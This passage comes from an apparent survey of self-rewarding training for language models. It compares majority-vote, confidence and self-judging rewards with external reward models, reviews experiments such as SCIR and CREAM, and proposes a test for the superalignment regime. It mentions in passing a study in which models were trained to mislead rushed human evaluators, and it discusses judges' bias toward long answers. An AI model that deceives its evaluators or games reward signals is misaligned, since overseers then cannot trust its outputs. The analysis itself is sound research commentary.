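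Much recent work on agreement tries to make voting more robust. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions, and otherwise uses the votes to rule answers out. It describes an earlier method, RESTRAIN, that gives several candidate answers partial credit and penalises responses in which the model has little confidence. According to Yang and colleagues, Co-Rewarding looks for agreement across differently worded versions of a question and takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the model. EMPO groups answers by meaning, so they don't have to match exactly. But *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most methods of this kind still treat an answer as correct largely because the model gives it often.

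### Rewards from confidence

A confidence reward can score a single answer, with no vote. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which rewards a model for being sure of each next token. Yang and colleagues give its formula as

$$R(o) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o_{<t})\big)$$

where $o$ is the response, $o_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, and $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Take a vocabulary of four tokens. If the model thinks all four equally likely, the term is 0. If it gives one token 70% and the others 10% each, the term is 0.43, and at 97% and 1% each it is 2.08.

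The formula has no term for whether the answer is right. A confidence reward can improve a model only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and tends to be more confident when it is right. Yang and colleagues state these two conditions for a similar entropy-based reward, and interpret the gains as bringing out abilities the model already had.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Intuitor matched training on known correct answers in mathematics, and sometimes did better than it on code and on following instructions. The newer *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether maximising average confidence leads to lasting improvement, and proposes comparing responses at several levels of certainty instead. Each response gets a reward of 0 or 1 depending on how it compares with the others.

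### Self-reward in 2026

Model-written judgments remain in use too, often in combination with other rewards. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about sound recordings, has a copy of the policy compare its lines of reasoning in pairs. With $K$ attempts at a question, attempt $k$ gets

$$R_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r(s_k, s_j)$$

where $r(s_k, s_j)$ is the result of comparing attempts $k$ and $j$. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, an attempt that beats five of seven rivals gets 0.71. Because the judge has the same weights as the policy, its standard stays close to what the policy can do. But *AudioRSI* adds this score to a reward for the final outcome and doesn't rely on self-judging alone.

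Yang and colleagues describe related methods that judge mathematical solutions one step at a time or let a translation model grade its own translations. *J-Zero* (2026) combines a challenger, a solver and a judge in a loop that starts with no training data.

It is harder to tell what developers use in commercial models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the published accounts of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, but notes that developers often document these practices only in part. DeepSeek-V4's developers report using a generative reward model, which writes out its verdicts, for tasks that are hard to verify. These accounts show that written criteria are common in large-scale training, but they do not show that commercial models score themselves, because a separate model can apply a rubric as easily as the model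 being trained can.

### The human input that remains

All of these methods start from a model pretrained mostly on human writing. They differ in what else people contribute and in how much they rely on other models.

| Method | Source of the reward for new answers | Remaining human input | Help from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | The policy's grades | Ranked answers, judging examples filtered by human rankings, a rubric | Llama 2-Chat writes the prompts and Claude 2 helps choose when to stop |
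| Meta-Rewarding | The policy's grades | The same judging examples and rubric, and a starting model trained on human feedback | Llama 2-Chat writes the prompts |
| DICE | The policy's probabilities | The choice of preference data and of a length penalty | GPT-4's verdicts in the starting data |
| Asking for better and worse answers | The mark requested | The wording of the two requests | GPT-4's verdicts in some of the starting data |
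| Agreement | A vote among the policy's answers | Questions with short answers, and a rule for comparing them | None needed for scoring |
| Confidence | The policy's probabilities | A choice of questions | None needed for scoring |

A rubric describes what people want in an answer, while a ranking also records which answers have it. People could still write a rubric for proofs they can't check, for instance one that gives a point if no step has a gap. But they couldn't rank those proofs reliably, so they would have no trustworthy way to filter the judging examples.

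Yuan and colleagues say that the judging examples are not strictly necessary, because a model that follows instructions can already judge. The examples had a large effect on Llama 2 but almost none on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the Meta-Rewarding experiment, where its agreement with people rose from 62.8% to 63.2%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed less new human input partly because Meta had already trained it on a lot of human feedback.

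Yuan and colleagues used an outside model to decide when to stop training. During DPO training, they saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with the previous copy's. This gave Claude 2 much less influence than labelling thousands of pairs would have, but it helped show when to stop, which the reward itself usually can't do. Chen and colleagues similarly chose the value of $\beta$ for each model by its results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge. DICE therefore labels its new pairs without external feedback, but its reported results still depend on some.

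"No external reward" is accurate if it means the policy alone scores the new answers within a round. This is true of every method in the table, though not of *AudioRSI*, which also rewards the outcome. The phrase is misleading as a description of the whole system. Yang and colleagues place self-rewarding and Meta-Rewarding on the border between human-grounded evaluation and rewards that no longer depend mainly on human judgment, and say a method's position depends on what evidence still anchors its judge.

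Agreement and confidence rewards come closest to a model literally supplying its own reward. They need no ranked answers or rubric, and they can start from a model that has never trained on human preferences, because they reward answers for being common or confident rather than for being good. They work only to the extent that the model's common or confident answers also tend to be right.

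## What happened when external rewards and self-rewards were compared

On the evidence so far, an off-the-shelf reward model doesn't usually make a self-improvement pipeline worse. Three groups have trained small models on an external reward model's choices and, in separate runs, on the models' own choices. In three of four tests, the external reward model raised scores and beat plain self-reward, though in two of those three it was supplemented by known correct answers. In the fourth test, it made no clear difference and self-judging did better. More elaborate forms of self-reward beat the external reward model in two of the three tests where it had raised scores, but those methods differed in much more than the source of the reward.

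### One round with Starling

The strongest result against external reward models comes from a single run in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally judges its own answers. For one round, Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times as large, chose the best and worst answers instead. Llama's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 25.47% to 24.63% in that round. With self-judging, it reached 27.85%.

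A fall of 0.84 points is too small to count as damage. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, and if each were either a win or a loss, a win rate near 25% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. Even the untrained model's score differed between tests by more than 0.84 points. The paper lists Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 22.92%, but the researchers got 24.57% in their own test, probably because they formatted the prompts differently.

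Self-judging's lead of 3.2 points is harder to dismiss, but some of it may come from training on pairs of judgments. The self-judging run that reached 27.85% used those pairs, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the run with Starling did. Without them, the self-judging model reached 26.93%, which would cut the lead to 2.3 points.

The researchers suspect that Starling is biased toward long answers. In the first round of the self-judging runs, they didn't use their length-control rule, which picks the shortest of the high-scoring answers. They only dropped pairs whose preferred answer was longer than 2,500 characters. They don't say whether they applied the same filter to Starling's pairs, or how long the resulting answers were. In a trial on the fourth round of self-rewarding, the model scored 34.7% with neither the rule nor the filter, and 32.9% with the filter. A difference in filtering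 could therefore explain much of Starling's deficit or hide a larger one.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also cites a much better result for an external reward model. SPPO, another iterative method, started from the same Llama model and used a reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. SPPO reached 38.77%, a gain of about 16 points, while Meta-Rewarding reached 39.44%.

A lead of 0.67 points over SPPO is well within the margin of error. The two methods also use different training algorithms, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. But SPPO's result shows that an external reward model can support a large improvement in the same policy. Meta-Rewarding matched SPPO's result with far less preference data, which supports the argument from cost.

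### Length bias

Reward models and judges often score longer answers higher even when the extra length adds nothing. The length-controlled win rate is meant to correct for this by estimating how often the judge would pick a model's answer if both answers were equally long.

Correcting for answer length can change the conclusion of an experiment. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds on its own written grades. Its ordinary win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its answers also grew from 1,549 characters to 2,871. Its length-controlled win rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%, after a peak of 26.7% in the first round, so nearly all of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

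The ordinary and length-controlled win rates can move in opposite directions. In the fourth round of self-rewarding in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, a stronger length rule cut the average answer from 2,063 characters to 1,806. The ordinary win rate fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-controlled one rose from 34.7% to 35.8%. Training with a reward model that scores longer answers higher could therefore raise the ordinary win rate without improving the length-controlled one. That may be what happened with Starling, but the paper reports only its length-controlled score.

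Self-rewards can also have a length bias, and some external reward models have little of it. When Zhou and colleagues trained another model, Mistral-7B, with an external reward model called Skywork, its answers became only about a third longer over three rounds. Answers lengthened more than that in two of the three self-reward runs.

### Four rewards for the same model

Those runs were part of the most useful comparison of the three, because it included several kinds of self-reward. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 6,000 example answers and then trained it for three rounds with DPO. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 4,000 prompts. The runs differed in how the researchers decided which answers were better:

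| Source of the preferences | Win rate at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's written grades | 10.65% | 12.58% | 11.37% | 10.74% | 1,192 |
| The model's implicit reward | 10.66% | 10.43% | 12.52% | 14.15% | 1,390 |
| Skywork, an external reward model | 10.18% | 12.09% | 14.09% | 15.91% | 1,291 |
| SCIR, which combines the first two | 10.81% | 14.51% | 18.49% | 24.92% | 1,941 |

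The win rates are length-controlled and the lengths are in characters. Skywork was a fully off-the-shelf reward model, since others had trained it on other models' answers and it stayed fixed throughout. It still improved the policy by nearly two points in every round. Zhou and colleagues suspect that distribution shift limited the gain, but they didn't test this by refitting the reward model.

The external reward model clearly beat the written grades, which left the policy's performance unchanged. Its lead over the implicit reward is less certain, because the implicit reward did slightly better on the ordinary win rate (11.4% against 10.7%) and on MT-Bench (5.91 against 5.80).

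The only possible sign of harm was in school mathematics, where accuracy fell from 37.2% to 35.1% in the Skywork run and hardly changed in the others. The researchers treat this as negligible. On a test of about 1,300 problems, a two-point drop could be due to chance, and the training prompts contained little mathematics.

### Why the written grades failed

After each round of ordinary self-rewarding, Zhou and colleagues compared Mistral-7B's written grades with its implicit reward. The two disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

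It is possible to work out what this implies. Suppose the written grades pick the better answer with probability $a$, the implicit reward does so with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = ab + (1-a)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The agreement is 50% only if $a$ or $b$ is 50%, so at least one of the two must be no more accurate than chance. A policy can't learn anything from chance-level judgments of its own answers. The written grades are more likely to be the problem, because on RewardBench Mistral-7B's written verdicts were right only about half of the time, and the implicit reward did better.

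Zhou and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation for part of the disagreement. On pairs the model has already trained on, the implicit reward mostly reproduces the previous round's grades. If the model has since become a better judge, its new grades should sometimes differ from the old ones. But disagreement alone doesn't show improvement, because a judge that guessed at random would also contradict the old grades half the time.

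### SCIR

The researchers' remedy, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), trains the two signals to agree. It works on pairs of answers that nobody has labelled:

1. The model says which answer is better in response to four versions of a judging prompt, made from two wordings and both orders of the answers. The method averages the probabilities it gives to each verdict.
2. The implicit reward gives a second probability that the first answer is better.
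3. If either signal is more than 70% confident, training moves the other one towards it.
4. DPO trains on the pair only if both signals prefer the same answer.

Write $P$ for the implicit reward's prediction and $Q$ for the written judgment's. The loss for the third step is

$$\mathbf{1}[P > 0.7]\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbf{1}[Q > 0.7]\,\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + H(P)\big)$$

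Each indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the prediction gives one of the answers a probability above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The KL terms measure how far apart the predictions are, with the confident one held fixed as the target. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, so adding it to the loss pushes the other prediction away from 50%. Without this term, the two signals could agree perfectly by giving both answers 50% on every pair. If the implicit reward gives an answer 80% and the written judgment gives it only 60%, the written judgment moves toward the implicit reward's prediction, and DPO trains on the pair because both favour the same answer.

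Keeping only the pairs on which two judges agree is sound if both are better than chance. If two independent judges are right 70% and 60% of the time, their shared verdicts are right 78% of the time. If the second judge is guessing, the shared verdicts are only as accurate as the first judge's. Zhou and colleagues found that shared verdicts were more accurate on RewardBench than either signal's verdicts alone. However, the better the training works, the less independent the two signals become, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right.

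SCIR finished nine points ahead of Skywork, but the two runs differed in many ways:

- SCIR penalised long answers in judging, and the Skywork run had no such penalty. The penalty began only in the third round, though, when SCIR already led by 18.5% to 14.1%.
- One of SCIR's two judging prompts is the one that AlpacaEval uses for its own grading, and SCIR's model had practised on 2,000 judging examples made from human preferences. The Skywork run had no examples of judging.
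- SCIR updated its preferences at every training step, while Skywork labelled the answers once per round.
- The Skywork run trained on the best and worst of four answers, while SCIR drew two of the four at random.
- SCIR's final answers were half as long again as the Skywork run's, which makes the comparison depend more on the length correction.

The researchers also ran the third round with one component of SCIR removed at a time. The win rate was 23.4% without the length penalty and 22.7% without the training for agreement, compared with 24.9% for the full method. No single component accounts for the lead. But each trial began from a model that had already trained with full SCIR for two rounds, so the results provide little evidence of how SCIR would have done without a component from the beginning.

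A developer could apply many of the same refinements to an external reward model, for example by penalising length and dropping pairs it ranks with low confidence. SCIR's result therefore shows that careful self-reward can beat a simple use of an external reward model, but not which would do better if both were used with equal care.

### CREAM

Wang and colleagues' CREAM also uses agreement, but between two versions of the model. The current model ranks five answers to each prompt by implicit reward, and the copy saved a round earlier ranks them too. Five answers make ten pairs. The method counts how many pairs the two rankings put in the same order and how many they reverse, which gives Kendall's coefficient

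$$\tau = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{reversed}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

If the rankings agree on eight pairs and reverse two, $\tau$ is 0.6 and the consistency rate $C$ is 0.8. CREAM averages $C$ over all prompts and uses it to weight two DPO losses, one for the model's own preference and one for the opposite preference. If $y^+$ is the answer ranked best and $y^-$ the one ranked worst,

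$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+)$$

Ordinary DPO pushes the implied probability that $y^+$ is better towards 100%. With $C$ at 0.8, this loss is instead lowest at 80%. The model therefore learns less confidently from preferences that have changed a lot since the previous round.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by exact match on five sets of questions with known answers, covering school science, common sense and school mathematics. No judge was involved in these scores, so a judge's preference for long answers couldn't distort them. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3 and Llama-2 models of about 7 billion parameters on 3,400 human-annotated examples. They call the result M1, and the models after one and two rounds of preference training M2 and M3. Average accuracy changed as follows:

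| Source of the preferences | Llama-3: M1 | M2 | M3 | Llama-2: M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External reward model with task labels | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
| Plain self-reward | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| CREAM | 80.24% | 81.72% | 83.37% | 49.35% | 48.83% | 50.51% |

The external scorer was InternLM2, an off-the-shelf reward model whose scores the researchers improved with the correct answers to the training questions. They call this scorer an "Oracle" and meant it to show the most that self-rewarding could achieve. No reward model would have those answers in the superalignment regime, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the reward model.

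With Llama-2, the external scorer added ten points, while CREAM added about one and plain self-reward lost nine. With Llama-3, CREAM overtook the external scorer in the last round, but almost all of its lead came from mathematics. The external run's accuracy on school mathematics rose from 78.4% to 80.8% in the first round and then fell to 76.0%. On the other four tests, the external run averaged 83.6% at the end and CREAM 83.8%.

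The fall in mathematics accuracy is the clearest case in these three papers of a policy getting worse under an external reward. It may be overoptimisation, though it is odd that a scorer with access to correct answers would cause it. A developer who measured accuracy after every round could have kept M2, which was almost as good as CREAM's final model.

Plain self-reward did more lasting harm. Wang and colleagues continued the Llama-3 runs up to M6, without an external run for comparison. Accuracy with plain self-reward fell to 68.6%, nearly twelve points below M1. CREAM peaked at 83.7% at M4, then declined slightly to 82.7%. When Llama-3 graded its answers in words instead of using the implicit reward, accuracy fell below its starting point after one round, to 77.6%.

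It is less clear why CREAM works. A simpler penalty, which discourages large differences in how training has changed the two answers' probabilities, took Llama-3 to 81.8% at M3. Its improvement over plain self-reward was about two-fifths of CREAM's. For the first round of preference training, the paper gives an average $C$ of 0.39, which would mean that CREAM put more weight on the reverse of the model's preferences than on the preferences themselves. Elsewhere it gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same comparison. Accuracy still rose by 1.5 points in that round. If 0.39 is correct, most of that gain probably had little to do with which answers the model had ranked higher.

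The same paper also tried replacing the earlier copy with an external reward model. The reward model ranked the answers, and its agreement with the policy was used to set $C$, while the policy still chose the preferred answers. After one round, this made almost no difference to Llama-3, but Llama-2 averaged 50.2%, compared with 48.8% when the earlier copy supplied the second ranking, because a weak policy's earlier copy is a poor check on its current judgment.

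### Whether better models need less outside help

At M3, the external scorer led plain self-reward by 19.3 points with Llama-2 but by only 1.4 with Llama-3. Supporters of self-reward would expect this, since they think a model's judgment improves as the model does. If the pattern continued, a strong enough model would do better with self-reward than with the external scorer.

Two models can't establish a trend, and Llama-3 had less room to improve because it already answered 80% of the questions correctly. Size alone also doesn't seem to be enough to make plain self-reward work. Wang and colleagues repeated the self-reward runs with a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, though without an external scorer. Plain self-reward still reduced its accuracy from 55.4% to 49.3%, while CREAM raised it to 57.5%.

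The model's earlier training may matter more. On RewardBench, Mistral-7B's written verdicts were right about 50% of the time, while those of Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had more training to follow instructions, were right about 60% of the time. Such training usually includes a lot of human-written or human-approved material. A model can therefore become a better judge by learning from more human judgment, and that kind of improvement may not continue past the human level.

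Some methods for small models combine the two kinds of reward. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) describes purely self-driven signals as often unstable and prone to drift. Its method gives the small model one good answer from a stronger teacher, then has it rank a group of answers using that example as a reference. This needs much less outside help than having the teacher score every answer, but it still requires a stronger teacher.

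### Why these tests don't reach the superalignment regime

All of these policies were weaker than the model used to evaluate them. AlpacaEval 2 compares each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo judges which is better. A policy as good as GPT-4 Turbo would win half of the comparisons, and the best policy here won 39%. When humans can no longer judge a model's work, there is no stronger judge to compare the runs.

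The tests also used tasks that people can judge. AlpacaEval consists mostly of everyday requests, and a teacher could check the answers to Wang and colleagues' questions. A reward model trained on people's preferences on tasks like these would have learned from mostly good labels, so the tests were unlikely to reveal the limit that Yuan and colleagues worry about.

The choice of judge may further favour external reward models. SPPO's reward model was trained partly on data from GPT-4, and GPT-4 Turbo then judged the policy trained with that reward model. If GPT-4 has a mistaken preference, a reward model that shares it would look better for passing it on to the policy. SCIR may have had a similar advantage from training on AlpacaEval's grading prompt.

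These experiments test two narrower claims. The first is that a fixed reward model soon becomes useless to an improving policy. The steady gains with Skywork over three rounds are evidence against this. The second is that small models already judge their own answers better than a good external reward model does, which was mostly false for plain self-reward.

### An experiment that would test it

A decisive experiment needs a policy that knows more than its evaluators, and questions whose correct answers the researchers know but hide from both. The evaluators could be people with too little time or expertise, and the policy could be a strong model with no preference training on the task. The researchers would first need to confirm that most evaluators choose the worse answer on some questions, because collecting more labels can't correct that kind of error.

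The 2024 experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained models that misled human evaluators already has some of the parts, including evaluators with only three minutes per question and an answer key from people without a time limit. But the researchers used the rushed judgments to test the policies, not to fit a reward model, and no policy trained on its own judgment. A fuller version would include these runs:

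| Run | Who or what chooses the better answer | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed external | A reward model fitted once to the evaluators' labels on an older model's answers | How an off-the-shelf reward model performs |
| Refitted external | The same reward model, with new labels from the evaluators every round | Whether fresh labels help when the evaluators are unreliable |
| Self-reward | The current policy | Whether the policy can do better than its evaluators' labels |
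| Frozen self-reward | A copy of the policy from before training | Whether the judge has to improve along with the policy |
| Random | A coin toss | How much comes from training on any pairs at all |
| Correct | The hidden answers | The most that this training could achieve |

The coin toss matters because a model can improve by practising a kind of answer however its answers are labelled, as the earlier experiments with small labellers suggest. The frozen copy tests whether self-reward helps because of what the policy knows or because the judge keeps improving, which the existing comparisons don't distinguish. If self-reward beats the external reward model but does no better than the frozen copy, the advantage comes from the policy's knowledge.

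Everything else should be the same across the runs, including the prompts, the number of pairs, the length rule and the training algorithm. The researchers should fix the number of rounds in advance, because a developer in the superalignment regime couldn't use the hidden answers to decide when to stop. They should also write new questions, so that the answers can't be in the policy's training data.

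They would then have to report accuracy separately for the questions that most evaluators got right and those that most got wrong. Suppose there are 600 of the first kind and 400 of the second, and the policy starts at 50% on both. If training with an external reward model raises accuracy to 70% on the first kind and lowers it to 35% on the second, overall accuracy still rises from 50% to 56%, which hides the decline on questions that most evaluators got wrong. Detecting a five-point difference between two runs on the second kind would take about 1,600 questions of that kind, or fewer if the runs tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. Each run would also need repeating because training results vary randomly.

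If the argument for self-reward is right, the external-reward runs should get worse on the questions that most evaluators get wrong, while the self-reward run improves. If a reward model can generalise well beyond its labels, the external-reward runs should improve too. All three runs could also get worse if the policy shares its evaluators' mistakes.

Evaluators are likely to make two kinds of mistake. A reader with three minutes may miss a sentence near the end of a passage, but a policy that has read the whole passage has no reason to repeat the error. Evaluators may also believe a common misconception, which the policy may share because it has probably read it many times. Self-rewards might therefore do much better than external rewards on the first kind of mistake and worse on the second. They would then be useful for work that is too long for people to check, but not for questions that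 people misunderstand.

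## What a model can and cannot learn from its own judgment

The argument's fourth premise is that a model's judgment improves as the model does. But when the model also supplies the reward, it isn't obvious where new information could come from. The model writes and scores the answers, training pushes it towards the ones it scored highly, and only the prompts come from outside.

People can improve an answer without new information. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers three times and keeps the total that came up twice will make fewer mistakes than someone who adds it once, even though nobody has told them the right total. A model can likewise do more work with what it already knows, and can work out consequences it had never spelled out. But it can't deduce the result of an experiment that nobody has run, or which of two treatments a particular patient would choose, unless its existing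 knowledge settles the question.

### Where the improvement comes from

*Mind the Gap* (2024) studies self-improvement through the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model recognises good answers and how well it produces them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give a simple version of the definition. Suppose a model writes $n$ answers to a question $x$ whose correct answer is $y^*$, and a verifier $f$ picks one of them. The verifier can be the same model, prompted to check its work. The two accuracies to compare are

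$$\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}} = P(y = y^*), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) = P\big(f(x, y_1, \dots, y_n) = y^*\big)$$

The gap is positive when $\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}$ is larger than the model's single-attempt accuracy. A model that is right on 45% of single attempts, but picks a correct answer from a batch 50% of the time, has a gap of five percentage points. Training it on the answers it picks can raise its single-attempt accuracy towards 50%.

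The gap can be negative, and it doesn't grow steadily with model size. *Mind the Gap* measured it on school mathematics for Qwen-1.5, a family of open models. When the models checked answers by multiple choice, the relative gap was 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, −6.1% for the 14-billion one and 4.6% for the 72-billion one. A negative gap means that picking one of the model's answers at random would work better than relying on its verdicts. But the 14-billion-parameter model had a positive gap of 1.8% when it reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict, so whether a model can teach itself depends partly on how the developer asks it to judge.

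*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) offers another account based on sharpening, which is any process that shifts a model's probability towards the answers to which it gives a high self-reward. The paper also describes a "sharpening mechanism", which holds when the answers with the highest self-reward are the best ones for the task. A developer can sharpen a model whether or not this mechanism holds.

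Sharpening is useful because finding a model's most likely answer can take a lot of computation. Suppose a model begins its answer with "perhaps" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time. After "perhaps" it chooses equally among three continuations, and after "yes" there is only one. The complete answer that starts with "yes" is the most likely, at 40%, while each of the others has 20%. But a program that picks the most likely word at each step will start with "perhaps" and so won't find that answer. Long answers have far too many possibilities to search, so training the model to give its most likely answers directly takes less computation.

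*Self-Improvement in Language Models* suggests that models often have "hidden knowledge" of this kind, where the self-reward tracks quality but high-scoring answers are hard to find. It cites the success of earlier self-training methods as evidence. The paper concedes that there is no advance reason to expect self-rewards to track performance on a given task. If they don't, sharpening makes the model more certain without making it more accurate.

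### Two questions and a majority vote

For example, a model might answer question A correctly in 60% of its attempts and question B correctly in 30%. On B, it gives one particular wrong answer in 45% of attempts, and the other 25% are spread across other wrong answers. The developer rewards the most common answer to each question, sampling enough attempts to always identify it. Training on one question doesn't affect the model's answers to the other.

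The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which DPO also relies on, multiplies the probability of a rewarded answer by some factor $k$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The chance of a correct answer becomes

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.6\,k}{0.6\,k + 0.4}, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.3}{0.45\,k + 0.55}$$

| Factor $k$ | Correct on A | Correct on B | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
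| 1 (before training) | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 4 | 86% | 13% | 49% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 50% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Mean accuracy rises from 45% to 50% and stops. This five-point gain equals the generation-verification gap, because the vote was right on one of the two questions from the start. Once the attempts are unanimous, voting can't improve the model further.

The mean hides a loss on question B. Before training, ten attempts had a 97% chance of including the right answer, so a better judge could have found it. After training, the model almost never produces the right answer, so a better judge introduced later would rarely have a correct attempt to choose.

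The result also depends on the mix of questions. If a share $s$ of them are like A and the rest like B, accuracy starts at $0.3 + 0.3s$ and ends at $s$, so training helps only if more than about 43% of the questions are like A. If one in three is like A, accuracy falls from 40% to 33%. The same method can raise accuracy on an easy set of problems and lower it on a hard one, and the reward rises in both cases.

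Real models don't learn each question separately. If practice on questions like A makes the right answer to B more common than the wrong one, as the *TTRL* result suggests it can, training pushes B to 100% instead. But this has to happen soon enough, because every training step also makes the wrong answer to B more likely. Yang and colleagues describe a method, TTRL-Guard, that detects when right answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. But as they point out about such safeguards, the reward still comes from the model's own distribution of answers.

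### A guarantee about confidence

The most ambitious attempt so far to prove that self-reward works comes from a group at Nanyang Technological University, in a preprint dated February 2026. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, define the self-reward as the log-probability that the current policy gives to an answer:

$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

The policy doesn't grade anything in words, as Yuan and colleagues' model did. An answer scores well simply because the model was likely to write it. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy, with the current policy as the reference model, gives

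$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose that each remaining wrong answer to the two questions has a probability of 5%, so A has eight of them and B has five.

| Round | Correct on A | Correct on B | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 62% |
| 2 | 100% | 16% | 58% |
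| 3 | 100% | 4% | 52% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy now rises in the first round and then falls, so the best time to stop is after one round. The scattered wrong answers lose their probability first, which helps on A and does little harm on B. The leading wrong answer on B then takes probability from the right one. The average self-reward does not reveal this decline, because it rises in every round.

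Fu and colleagues' theorem concerns a model that has to learn this update from a limited number of samples, $n$ in each round. It rests on these assumptions:

- The family of models in training contains the policy that maximises the objective.
- In every round and on every prompt, the model gives its own most likely answer a probability of at least $c$, where $c$ is above zero.
- That answer always leads its nearest rival by a log-ratio of at least $\gamma$, so there are no ties.
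- The constant $\beta$ is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 samples it is about 0.01, which makes each round far more drastic than the squaring in the table.

Write $y_T^*(x)$ for the model's most likely answer after $T$ rounds, and $\kappa_0$ for the average, over prompts, of one divided by the starting model's probability for its most likely answer. A starting model that is unsure of everything has a large $\kappa_0$. Let $u$ be the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure, meaning that it gives its favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem limits $u$ as follows:

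$$u \;\lesssim\; \frac{F + S}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad F = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}}, \qquad S = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{\,T-1}}}$$

With enough samples, the model becomes nearly certain of its top answer, $y_T^*$, on nearly every prompt. But the theorem doesn't require that answer to be correct or to match a human preference. On question B, a model that gives the wrong answer 99% of the time fully satisfies the theorem's conclusion. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds only make the model consistent with itself and aren't meant to fit any outside preference. To conclude that the answers also improve, a reader has to assume that the sharpening mechanism works, which is the claim in question.

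Their main claim is that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over the rounds, because $T$ appears in the exponent in $S$. This claim is weaker than it looks, because the constant $c$ is a minimum over all rounds, including the start, so $\kappa_0$ can never be larger than $1/c$. $S$ therefore never exceeds $F$, which means that any number of extra rounds can at most halve the limit, and a poor starting model still worsens that limit through $c$.

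For long answers, $c$ is tiny. If a model gives each of 500 tokens a 95% chance, its most likely answer has a probability of about 7 in a trillion, and the limit is uninformative until each round has over 100 billion samples. The theorem is more informative for short answers with a few likely candidates.

A log-probability reward scores the whole response, including its wording. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time but phrases it in twenty equally likely ways, and reaches a wrong answer 10% of the time, always in the same words. Each right response has a probability of 3%, so the wrong one gets the highest reward, even though a vote on final answers would pick the right answer by a wide margin. The reward also favours short responses, because each additional token can only lower the total log-probability.

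The paper's negative result is better supported. The paper proves that on some problems, a single round of self-reward must often fail if the starting model is very unsure and samples are few, whatever algorithm the developer uses. Confidence does correlate with correctness on many reasoning tasks, and Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which log-probability did better than trained reward models. Still, Yang and colleagues seem right to advise against treating a model's confidence as its chance of being correct without calibrating it or checking it against something else.

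### What happened when training continued

Shafayat and colleagues tested majority voting for much longer than most earlier studies, which had stopped after one or a few rounds. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics. At each step the model attempted 16 problems 32 times each, and a majority vote set the rewards. A parallel run used the correct answers instead. The researchers then tested both models on competition problems that were not in the training data.

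At first the two runs performed similarly. With training problems from MATH, a standard set, and from past rounds of the American competition AIME, voting matched the best accuracy of training on correct answers. On each of the three training sets, it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy without using an answer key. This is the best evidence in this area that a model has useful knowledge it wasn't expressing.

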